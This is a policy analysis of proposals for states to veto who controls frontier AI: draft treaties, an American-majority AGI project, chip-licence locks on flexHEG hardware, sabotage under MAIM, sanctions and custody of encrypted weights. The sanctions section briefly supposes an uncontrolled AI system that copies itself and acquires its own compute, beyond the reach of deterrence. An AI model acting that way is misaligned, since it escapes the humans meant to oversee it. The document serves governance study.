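Either country's inspector could stop a training run from starting by withholding approval, which suits a treaty meant to slow AI down. But either country could also block a tighter limit, which would work against that aim by leaving the old limit in place. The director-general could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

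Either government could block a reduction in the training limit, which could matter within a few years. The same paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If this continued, a run at the legal limit after three years would produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. The draft treaty tries to avoid the problem by banning research that makes training more efficient, but that ban is much harder to check than a count of chips. A government would not need long to exploit a lapse, because ten thousand H100s could complete a run at the limit in little more than a day.

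Other states would have little influence over any of this. The Council could invite states of its choice to its discussions, but they would have no vote. A country such as Brazil would have to join the agreement and accept rules made by the United States and China, or lose access to AI chips.

An earlier draft, the model treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give middle powers more say in who held the blocking power. Under *Article III*, a conference of all the member states determines overall policy and elects the Executive Council, so the United States and China would have to risk losing an election.

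The 2025 draft appoints no controller for frontier AI, because its aim is that nobody builds a more capable system. The ban would still favor existing developers, who could keep running the models they had already trained, including many trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, while a newcomer could never lawfully train one that large. This resembles the cut-off date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although models with published weights would reduce the inequality because anyone could still use them.

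Two rules in the draft would also let states judge who was behind a project. Under the first, an American and a Chinese inspector must check that a training run uses only permitted methods, but Article IV lets either one withhold approval and does not list the acceptable reasons. The American inspector could therefore refuse a harmless run in China because the United States distrusted the laboratory, and the Chinese inspector could do the same in California. If India later joined the Council, it would gain a veto over the technical body but, as the article is worded, it would not gain an inspector whose approval was required.

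The other rule would require a member to give fourteen days' notice before transferring AI chips, even within its own borders, and to get the technical body's approval. Because either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, each could stop a particular recipient from acquiring more chips. The rule would cover some changes of control that ordinary merger law misses, such as a government moving a company's chips to a military site. It would not apply if a company changed its directors but its chips stayed where they were.

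Ending the ban would reopen the question of who should control frontier AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting it might include a globally monitored development project, better methods for making AI safe, and measures against the concentration of power. Someone would have to run that project. If the ordinary Council rule applied, the United States and China could each block any arrangement, and the ban would then continue by default.

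### An international project with an American majority

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, addresses the problem that MIRI postpones. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is unusually specific about votes, though it is a work in progress and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

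The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group so that China could more easily join later. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

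Voting power would depend on how much of the project each country owned:

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include those on the values and goals that developers train into the system, the release of its weights, and its deployment. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States could block a major decision alone, as could any four other founders together.

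Even if states outside the founding group acquired all the remaining 33% of shares and every share carried a vote, they would fall just short of the third they needed to block a major decision. The United States and the eight other founders would have 67% between them, barely enough to pass one.

The American position could be even stronger, because companies may buy shares under the proposal but may not vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and the count excluded their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and only the requirement for six founders would restrain it.

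This requirement would let a group of middle powers stop the United States from deploying a system that it mostly owned. However, the eight countries concerned are all American allies, and four of them would have to refuse together. Training a larger model is also missing from the list of major decisions. If it counted as an ordinary one, the allies could block deployment, but the United States could continue building more capable systems.

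Forethought adds two physical safeguards against an American takeover. All the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the complete set unless six of the nine agreed. Any four founders could then stop one government from taking the system for itself, which comes close to a veto over a change of control.

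The voting rule lets the United States veto major decisions, but the encryption rule gives it no veto over decrypting the weights, which Washington might dislike. Six of its allies could in principle combine their parts to decrypt them, and they would have half the data centres outside American territory. Deploying the model without American agreement would then break the project's voting rules, but to prevent it the United States would have to rely on those rules or on its power to shut the data centres down.

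Forethought's proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The American company Comsat began with about 61% of Intelsat's votes under temporary agreements, but permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. Forethought's proposed treaty would likewise be temporary, to be replaced within five years of the creation of AGI, or in 2045 if that came first.

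The comparison somewhat supports the idea that a dominant country may later accept a smaller share. But Comsat had a reason to compromise, because a global satellite network needed foreign partners to build ground stations and carry traffic. A country that had controlled AGI for five years might need its partners much less than it did when it signed the treaty.

Countries that stopped their own frontier training would have few votes, but in exchange they would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a share of its returns and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade. The project would therefore block rival controllers to create a single one. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. The choice of company is also not listed among the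 major decisions, so the United States could probably make it alone.

Forethought wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, but it accepts the American majority because it doubts that the United States would join on other terms. The plan would check American power only if the four allies were willing to refuse the United States when it mattered. If they didn't dare because they depended on American protection, the plan would mostly give an American monopoly more money, more chips and a better reputation.

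### Buying shares in the developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a less drastic arrangement in 2025, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host country's government, and investors from around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares. This would not require a new international laboratory, and it would spread the profits more widely than a national project would.

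Governments that bought shares in an AI company could vote on some of its decisions, but the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic leave ordinary shareholders little say over who runs either company. If twenty governments each bought 1% of either company, they would have a financial interest in its success but almost no power to stop anyone from taking control of it.

The home government would also keep its own veto over the investors. If Saudi Arabia or China tried to buy enough of an American developer to influence it, CFIUS could review the purchase and the president could prohibit it. Foreign states could therefore own part of the company only while the United States accepted them as owners.

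A special share like the one the British government owns in Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, would work better. It limits how much of the company any one foreigner may hold, which lets the government keep out an unwelcome buyer but not choose the owner. Several states could jointly hold a similar share in each frontier developer. It would carry no dividend or board seat, only the right to refuse a new controller under an agreed voting rule.

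Bostrom's proposal, which aims mainly to spread ownership, does not need such a share but could include one. The share would work best for blocking sales and mergers, and a carefully written one might cover the succession to a founder such as Mark Zuckerberg. It could do nothing about stolen weights, and it would not stop the home government from seizing the developer, because that government could cancel the share by law. It would also leave the people already in charge in place, since it would cover only new controllers.

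### Consortia, licences and access to chips

The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, resembles the Baruch Plan more than any other AI proposal does. Member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one secure, jointly supported institution. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains its own draft of a worldwide moratorium, describes the consortium as overseeing a halt above a certain amount of compute. This description is incomplete, because the consortium would also be the only body exempt from the halt.

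Under such a monopoly, a state's power would depend on how the consortium made decisions. If every member could veto training runs, the consortium might never build anything. If a majority could direct it, the outvoted members would have given up their own developers and could not stop the consortium's system. The Soviet Union expected to be in much the same position under the authority Baruch proposed.

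Belfield describes four institutions that could exist separately or support one another. National regulators would require risk assessments and advance approval, collect reports on how data centres are used, and check models before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Both would mainly stop unsafe systems, so a developer that passed the tests could proceed even if many countries feared its owners.

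His Secure Chips Agreement would have more effect on who could become a candidate, since only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. But a certified American government could still use AI to dominate other countries. A state that makes its own chips would also lose less by refusing certification, and China is trying to make its own.

The fourth institution is an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would develop frontier AI. Through it, the United States and its allies would choose for themselves who controls the technology. Depending on which of Belfield's four institutions they adopted, governments could therefore limit dangerous systems, exclude some states and choose a winner at the same time.

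Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, oversee audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The audits would cover the model, its security and the developer's management, and the institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Auditing management comes closer to examining who is in charge than testing the model does. It might reveal, for example, that one person could copy the weights without anyone else's approval. But the institutes would be judging whether the risk was acceptable, so a well-run developer under an ambitious government might pass every audit.

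Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also focus on the process of development. They argue that states can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Such constraints would give veto holders evidence about what a candidate was doing, without which they could hardly judge it. The constraints would not determine whether veto holders could refuse a candidate that complied.

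Governments have mostly suggested similar measures. According to *Look to the Skies*, the proposals at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 included new conventions, incident reporting and mandatory testing. More than 30 countries supported a declaration led by Finland and Norway that AI should remain under human direction and control, but it does not specify which humans should have that control.

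### The closest scheme to a veto over controllers

The table separates the power to stop a system from the power to exclude a controller. A scheme that bans all development outside one project stops other systems, excludes other controllers, and makes whoever runs that project the controller.

| Scheme | Can it block systems? | Can it block controllers? | Does it appoint one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, for atomic energy | Yes | Yes, every national programme | Yes, an international authority |
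| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Yes, above set limits or by refusing approval | Indirectly, through inspectors and chip transfers | No |
| Forethought's project | Yes, inside and outside the project | Yes, all rivals; four founders can also withhold the weights | Yes, a project with an American majority |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Only through the home government's rules | Only with enough shareholder votes | No, the companies keep control |
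| Multinational AGI Consortium | Yes, outside the consortium | Yes, all rivals | Yes, the consortium |
| Belfield's regulation and agency | Yes | No | No |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Indirectly, by limiting chips | Yes, in states without certified regulation | No |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, the partnership |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Yes, by pausing development | No | No |

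None of these schemes provides a veto solely over who controls frontier AI. The closest is the rule in MIRI's draft that lets an American or Chinese inspector refuse a training run. It lets named states block a run without limiting them to a list of reasons, and it does not replace the refused developer with another. Turning it into a veto over controllers would still require four large changes.

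States would have to decide who may control a frontier system instead of which training runs to allow, because a dangerous owner can carry out a harmless run and control can change hands long after training ends. Review would therefore have to begin when a developer prepared to train a system or planned to transfer its weights, or when a different person or government became able to direct it.

The treaty would also have to let developers train frontier systems if the states had not refused them. MIRI's limits would prohibit every developer from training a new system at today's frontier, so the states would have no new controller to judge.

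A third change is that a state's silence would no longer count as a refusal. In the draft, a training run cannot begin without both inspectors' written approval, so either country can stop it by doing nothing. With a veto right, the candidate could go ahead unless the states voted to refuse it before a deadline.

Finally, the United States and China could not each keep a veto, since together they could refuse all eight leading developers. Suppose instead that nine states voted, including both powers, and that refusing a candidate took six votes. The United States could then protect one of its developers only if at least three other states sided with it. If the treaty also allowed no more than two refusals in force at once, at least six of the eight developers would remain, so the group could not pick a winner by refusing all the others.

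Under that cap, the nine states could keep control away from a particular company, but not from either of the two governments that many of them fear most. Refusing the American government would exclude all five American developers, and refusing the Chinese government would exclude three, so either refusal would exceed the cap. If the states raised the cap to five, they could exclude the American developers, but they would then leave control to the Chinese ones.

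Scher and colleagues would object to these changes more fundamentally. They want to stop superintelligence because they think nobody yet knows how to control it, including the developers that other states would accept. A veto over who controls it would still let any of those developers build it. The changes therefore make sense only for states that worry more about who would control a superintelligence than about whether anyone could control it.

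## How a refused candidate could be stopped

A developer refused by vote would still have its chips, staff and model weights. If it carried on anyway, the states would have to cut off something it needed, damage its work or penalize it heavily enough to make it stop.

| Method | Who must cooperate | Time to take effect | Candidates it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding new chips | The few states that host the supply chain | Months to years | Developers with large stocks or their own supply |
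| Letting chip licences lapse | Enough approving states to withhold the signatures | One licence period, perhaps three months | Anyone with older chips |
| Sabotage | One state with good spies and hackers | Hours, once prepared | Hidden projects, and states ready to retaliate |
| Sanctions and refusal to deal | The candidate's main customers and suppliers | Months to years | Governments that want nothing from abroad |

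### Withholding chips

An advanced AI chip needs inputs from several countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia, in California, designs more AI chips than anyone else, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips at home.

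Each of these governments can therefore disrupt production alone, but some can do so more selectively than others. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying and servicing its machines, TSMC would eventually struggle to make chips for any customer. Taiwan could be more selective, because TSMC makes chips to order and could turn away one designer while serving the rest.

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020 because the United States had barred chipmakers from using American equipment to make Huawei's designs without a licence. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. The United States has a lot of leverage over the Netherlands and Taiwan, since ASML makes a vital part of its machines in San Diego and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Either government would have to withstand that pressure to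 block an American developer.

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this control to chips that have already left the country. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them from data centres in neighbouring countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers as a result. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using such data centres to get around existing limits.

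Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company might rent amounts below the limit from several unconnected data centres, but that would help it run models more than train a large one.

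National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company. Data centres that already rent to such companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for companies headquartered in America.

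The rule works much like a class exclusion with a single veto holder. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule requires a licence instead of banning sales, so American officials can still approve the customers they choose. The rule restricts access to chips more than it protects models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed an earlier export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. To stop an American developer from sending its weights abroad, officials would need another power, such as the kind of letter Anthropic received in June.

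The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law that would.

It may not survive a trade deal either, because a refusal that depends on one government's export policy lasts only until that government wants something else more. It took effect on the day President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that chip controls remained unresolved. Trump had suggested that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of press reports by Head Topics.

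Existing stocks of chips are the larger weakness. If OpenAI devoted all the compute it was using at the end of 2025 to one training run, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours at the same assumed speed, without buying another chip. It would need far fewer chips just to keep running a model it had already trained.

A ban on new chips would still weaken a developer over time. If the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, the share held by a developer that got no more chips would fall by half in nine months and by about 94% in three years. That would push most companies off the frontier. But the ban might work too slowly against a developer whose AI systems were speeding up its own research, the case that would worry other states most.

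Developers that rent their computing power are easier to stop than those that own it. Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave could disconnect OpenAI within hours, but all three are American companies, so other states would need the US government's help. Google owns its chips and data centres, so no cloud provider could disconnect it.

### Chips that stop without approval

States could avoid the problem of stocks, at least for future chips, by making those chips depend on continuing approval. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to do this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a small second chip, called the guarantee processor. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

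A licence system based on this hardware could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds the approving states' public keys into the guarantee processor.
2. Each device gets a licence with an expiry date.
3. Before that date, the approving states decide whether to sign a new licence with their private keys.
4. The guarantee processor checks the signatures. If it has too few when its clock reaches the expiry date, the AI chip stops working.

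To refuse one developer, the states would let the licences on its chips expire while renewing everyone else's. They would need a reliable register of who owned each chip, which is one reason Aarne and Petrie want inspections and supply-chain tracking alongside the hardware.

Suppose n states can sign and a licence needs k signatures. If r states refuse, n − r can still sign, so the licence fails when n − r is less than k. Blocking it therefore takes at least n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. With five states and four required signatures, one refusal still leaves four states to sign, so blocking the licence takes two.

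A developer would need approval repeatedly. The last column below shows its chance of passing every three-monthly renewal in a year if each of five states independently withholds its signature 5% of the time.

| Signatures needed (k) | Refusals that block | Chance of four renewals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 91% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 36% |

A state that objected in March would probably still object in June, so real refusals would not be independent. Even so, a unanimity rule that might be tolerable for one decision becomes much harsher when states apply it every few months. At the other extreme, if k = 1, one friendly state can keep a developer's chips running, and they stop only if all five states refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest this version as protection against abuse.

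They also discuss the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute. They don't expect states to use this power regularly. It is meant to give countries that had fallen behind some leverage to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. They also offer a case for letting any major state stop AI development by withholding its signature. Since AI development could affect everyone's survival, it seems reasonable to require every major party's consent.

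That argument is stronger for research than for everyday use. If hospitals and power companies depended on the same chips, one state could threaten to shut them all down. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that the veto might apply only to chips used for developing AI. They suggest several fallbacks for rules that cover every chip:

- A majority of the approving states could extend the current rules when the full group could not agree on new ones.
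- Chips whose approval had expired could revert to a restricted mode, in which small clusters could still run anything and larger ones could run models that had already passed as safe.
- States could agree that future rules may only become looser, so nobody would have to fear new restrictions.

If extensions need a majority of only three approvers, any two could coerce the third by refusing to extend. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. The restricted mode seems better suited to a veto over controllers, because customers could keep using an approved model while the refused developer could no longer train a new one. But Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

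The worst failure would be for one state to find a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuse to sign anyone else's, leaving it with the only working data centres. To make this harder, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also test one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a model's weights, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

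In 2025 the full system was still a design, though some parts existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure signing on the chip was one to three years away. Many AI chips could already do it, but nobody knew how well they would resist a determined attack. The same paper estimated one to five years for seals, cameras and similar devices, which would reveal tampering but not prevent it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor would need a trustworthy clock, because an owner who could stop the clock could keep using a licence after it should have expired.

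Older chips would stay outside the system unless their owners handed them in for conversion. If every new chip had a lock and capacity kept doubling every nine months, unlocked chips would fall to about 6% of the world's AI compute in three years, but that would still be as much as the whole world had when the system began.

A refusal might also lead the candidate's government to leave the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model this by assigning a value of 1 to staying in and U to winning an AI race. The first state to break the agreement can expect a value of U × (1 − d) × w, where d is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the probability that this state wins if it doesn't. With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, breaking the agreement has a higher expected value than staying in only if w is above 0.74.

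This assumes that a state that stays in the agreement keeps its present position. Suppose instead that a refusal cut the value of staying from 1 to 0.6. Breaking the agreement would then be the better choice whenever w was above 0.44, so the state would leave even if it had no head start. The numbers are invented, but a refusal that lowers the value of staying makes leaving more attractive, so the locks would be tested hardest by governments whose developers had just lost a vote.

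### Sabotage as a veto

Some states could stop a candidate today without special chips or a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. Their argument has four premises:

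- A rival with much more powerful AI threatens other states' survival, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
- Those states can find out about the project in time, for example by hacking the developers' phones or office messages.
- They can disable it by bribing insiders, corrupting its training, or attacking its power and cooling. Missiles are a last resort.
- The developer cannot protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and spies could still get in.

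If every government believes all this, none should attempt a monopoly. This amounts to a veto that any one capable rival can use without an agreement. The rival doesn't need a vote, doesn't have to give reasons, and can refuse any number of times.

Few states would hold this veto in practice. The United States and China could probably sabotage each other's developers, but Brazil or Kenya probably could not. If one power could disable every foreign project and protect its own, it could also use sabotage to put itself in control of frontier AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly says that a stable standoff requires each side to have enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it.

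Other governments might not be able to tell that a refused candidate was going ahead. Investigators can look for large data centres, but a company training its next product may look much the same as a government seeking dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that tests often measure it badly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works only if the main governments already believe in it, since a government that has not understood the threat will not back down.

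Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend attacks that pass for ordinary bugs, since these cause less diplomatic trouble. But a government that thinks its training run failed by accident will start another. It has to recognise the sabotage to learn anything from it, and then it has a reason to retaliate.

Timing is at least as hard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of striking. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

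V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when π is one half, and 910 when π is one tenth. States that can reliably retaliate therefore make a first strike unattractive. The paper argues that an AI race has no equivalent threat of retaliation, because a country that reached human-level AI first and kept control of it would dominate its rivals completely. Rivals would therefore have to sabotage its project before it reached that point.

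The assumption of complete dominance is very strong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. But governments might still have little time to act. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, ten months' worth of progress would happen while a rival spent a month confirming a report.

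Governments that respond by acting on weaker evidence make escalation more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a sudden shift in power can make states quick to attack in a crisis, even when the fear is mistaken. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce the danger by agreeing on which attacks count as more serious than others, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities. These measures are sensible, but they require much of the negotiation that MAIM was supposed to avoid.

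The precedents are only somewhat reassuring. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran was also much weaker than the United States, so attacking it carried less risk of escalation than a Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so MAIM could be dangerous and still be safer than having no deterrence. They expect MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making powerful AI easier to build.

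### Sanctions and refusal to deal

States that cannot sabotage a data centre can still refuse to do business with whoever controls it. They could ban the developer's services, stop their banks from paying it and sue it over assets on their territory. States with large markets would have to take part, because otherwise the developer could sell elsewhere.

Refusing to recognise a controller can block its access to property abroad. Britain stopped recognising Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president in 2019, and his government then could not withdraw about 31 tonnes of gold from the Bank of England, though he continued to govern in Caracas. States could similarly treat a developer's foreign data centres as still belonging to its previous owners, but its servers at home would keep running. Bulgaria's unrecognised prince eventually made concessions, but a controller that wanted nothing from other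 states would not.

Sanctions also would not affect an AI system that nobody controlled. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that deterrence works only on an adversary that understands threats and wants to avoid punishment. A system that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power might have no reason to respond to sanctions, lawsuits or even bombing.

Some people would go further than sanctions. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that members of a treaty against superintelligence might have to use military force against a country determined to build it. It adds that force would rarely be needed, if ever, because leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build it.

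That reasoning does not carry over to a veto over controllers. States that refused developer X while letting developer Y continue could hardly claim that the technology was certain suicide. X's government would see a prize going to a rival and might well fight for it. A threat of force would therefore be less persuasive under a veto than under a complete ban, and carrying it out would be harder to justify.

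### Who holds the system afterwards

If the states stop a candidate, somebody still has the chips and the weights. The easiest answer is to leave them with the incumbent. This works for a blocked sale, because the seller keeps the company, but not when the refused candidate is the incumbent. It can also leave other countries exposed to a government they fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the possibility that the United States might use a decisive lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. A state with that fear would gain little from a veto that stopped every challenger and left the American system in place.

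Freezing the system would stop anyone from using it for a while. The states could withhold chip licences or encrypt the weights, and decide later what to do with it. But whoever can end the freeze has power over the system in the meantime. In 2022 the European Union froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Two years later it began sending profits earned on the money to Ukraine, although Russia still legally owned the assets. States holding a frozen AI system could be similarly tempted to use it, especially in a crisis it might help them solve.

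A freeze also helps competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in late 2026, so freezing one company's best model would probably put the other ahead within weeks. The states would then be helping the other company gain control, even if they intended only to refuse the first.

Deleting the model has the same effect and is permanent. Outsiders could hardly confirm that every copy was gone, as with the technology Meta acquired from Manus. The developer's engineers could train a replacement unless the states also restricted its computing power. Deletion makes most sense when the model itself is dangerous, but that danger is more a reason for a safety rule than for a veto over who controls the model.

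Joint custody sounds fairer, because no state would hold the system alone. The states could divide the key to the encrypted weights using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each state gets a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, since a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Any two states can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. With curves of higher degree, the group can require three or more states to combine their points.

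The number of shares needed to unlock the weights determines who controls the system. If five states hold shares and any three can unlock the weights, three allies can control the system without asking the other two. If all five shares are necessary, any one state can keep the system locked and demand something in return for its consent, and losing one share makes the weights useless to everyone. Forethought's six-of-nine rule falls between these extremes.

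Encryption protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To run the model, somebody has to decrypt the weights on chips in some country, where the operator might copy them or the local government might seize them. Aarne and Petrie think secure hardware could eventually let several states run a model without being able to extract its weights. Even then, the custodians would need engineers who understood the system. Most of those would probably come from the refused developer, so the company could keep much of the practical control even after losing the vote.

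A temporary custodian may refuse to leave. In 1920 the League of Nations appointed South Africa to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, on its behalf. The UN General Assembly ended that arrangement in 1966, and the International Court of Justice declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1971. South Africa stayed until 1990 because it had troops and officials there and the UN did not.

If a veto is meant to block a candidate without appointing another, the least bad option is probably a short freeze on training and new uses, during which existing customers could still run models the states have already approved. A fixed end date would limit the custodians' power, but the refused candidate could wait for it. If the system then returned to that candidate automatically, the veto would only have delayed them, and if it passed automatically to someone else, the states would have had to name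 a successor in advance.

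## Whether governments and developers would accept such a veto

The United States has rejected international control of AI, so it would almost certainly refuse to let other states veto its developers. China wants more international cooperation but objects to groups that exclude countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and many middle powers have asked for common rules and testing, but none appears to have asked for a right to block a particular party from controlling frontier AI.

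### The American position

On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States would refuse any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said American lawmakers would regulate for the American people and other governments should do the same for theirs. He supported international dialogue, but Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he warned it must not "drift towards global governance". He had given the Council much the same message a year earlier.

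Trump repeated the point on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, which President Xi was chairing. He called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in The Daily Jagran, 2026).

A veto would not need a global regulator, because the states that held it could step in only when they objected to a developer having control. The US government probably still wouldn't accept one, since letting Brazil or France decide whether OpenAI may keep its own system is a bigger intrusion than asking OpenAI to pass a common test.

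The US government accepts vetoes that it alone holds. It can stop a foreigner from buying an American developer, and in June it took Anthropic's best models offline by sending a letter. But even at home it has avoided a formal power to refuse model releases. An executive order that Trump signed the same month tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security-policy centre.

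On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He then chose four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The auditors might collect some of the evidence that veto holders would need, but the accord gives no foreign government a right to see it or act on it.

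A future president might be more willing, but a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but a successor could abandon it just as easily.

### China's position

Xi sounds more open to shared rules. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran also reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. In Washington that September, he said AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

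China's main institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang put it forward in July 2025, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The organisation would coordinate rules and help developing countries build their own AI, but it would not decide who may control a frontier system. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and Beijing could easily describe a group of veto holders that way.

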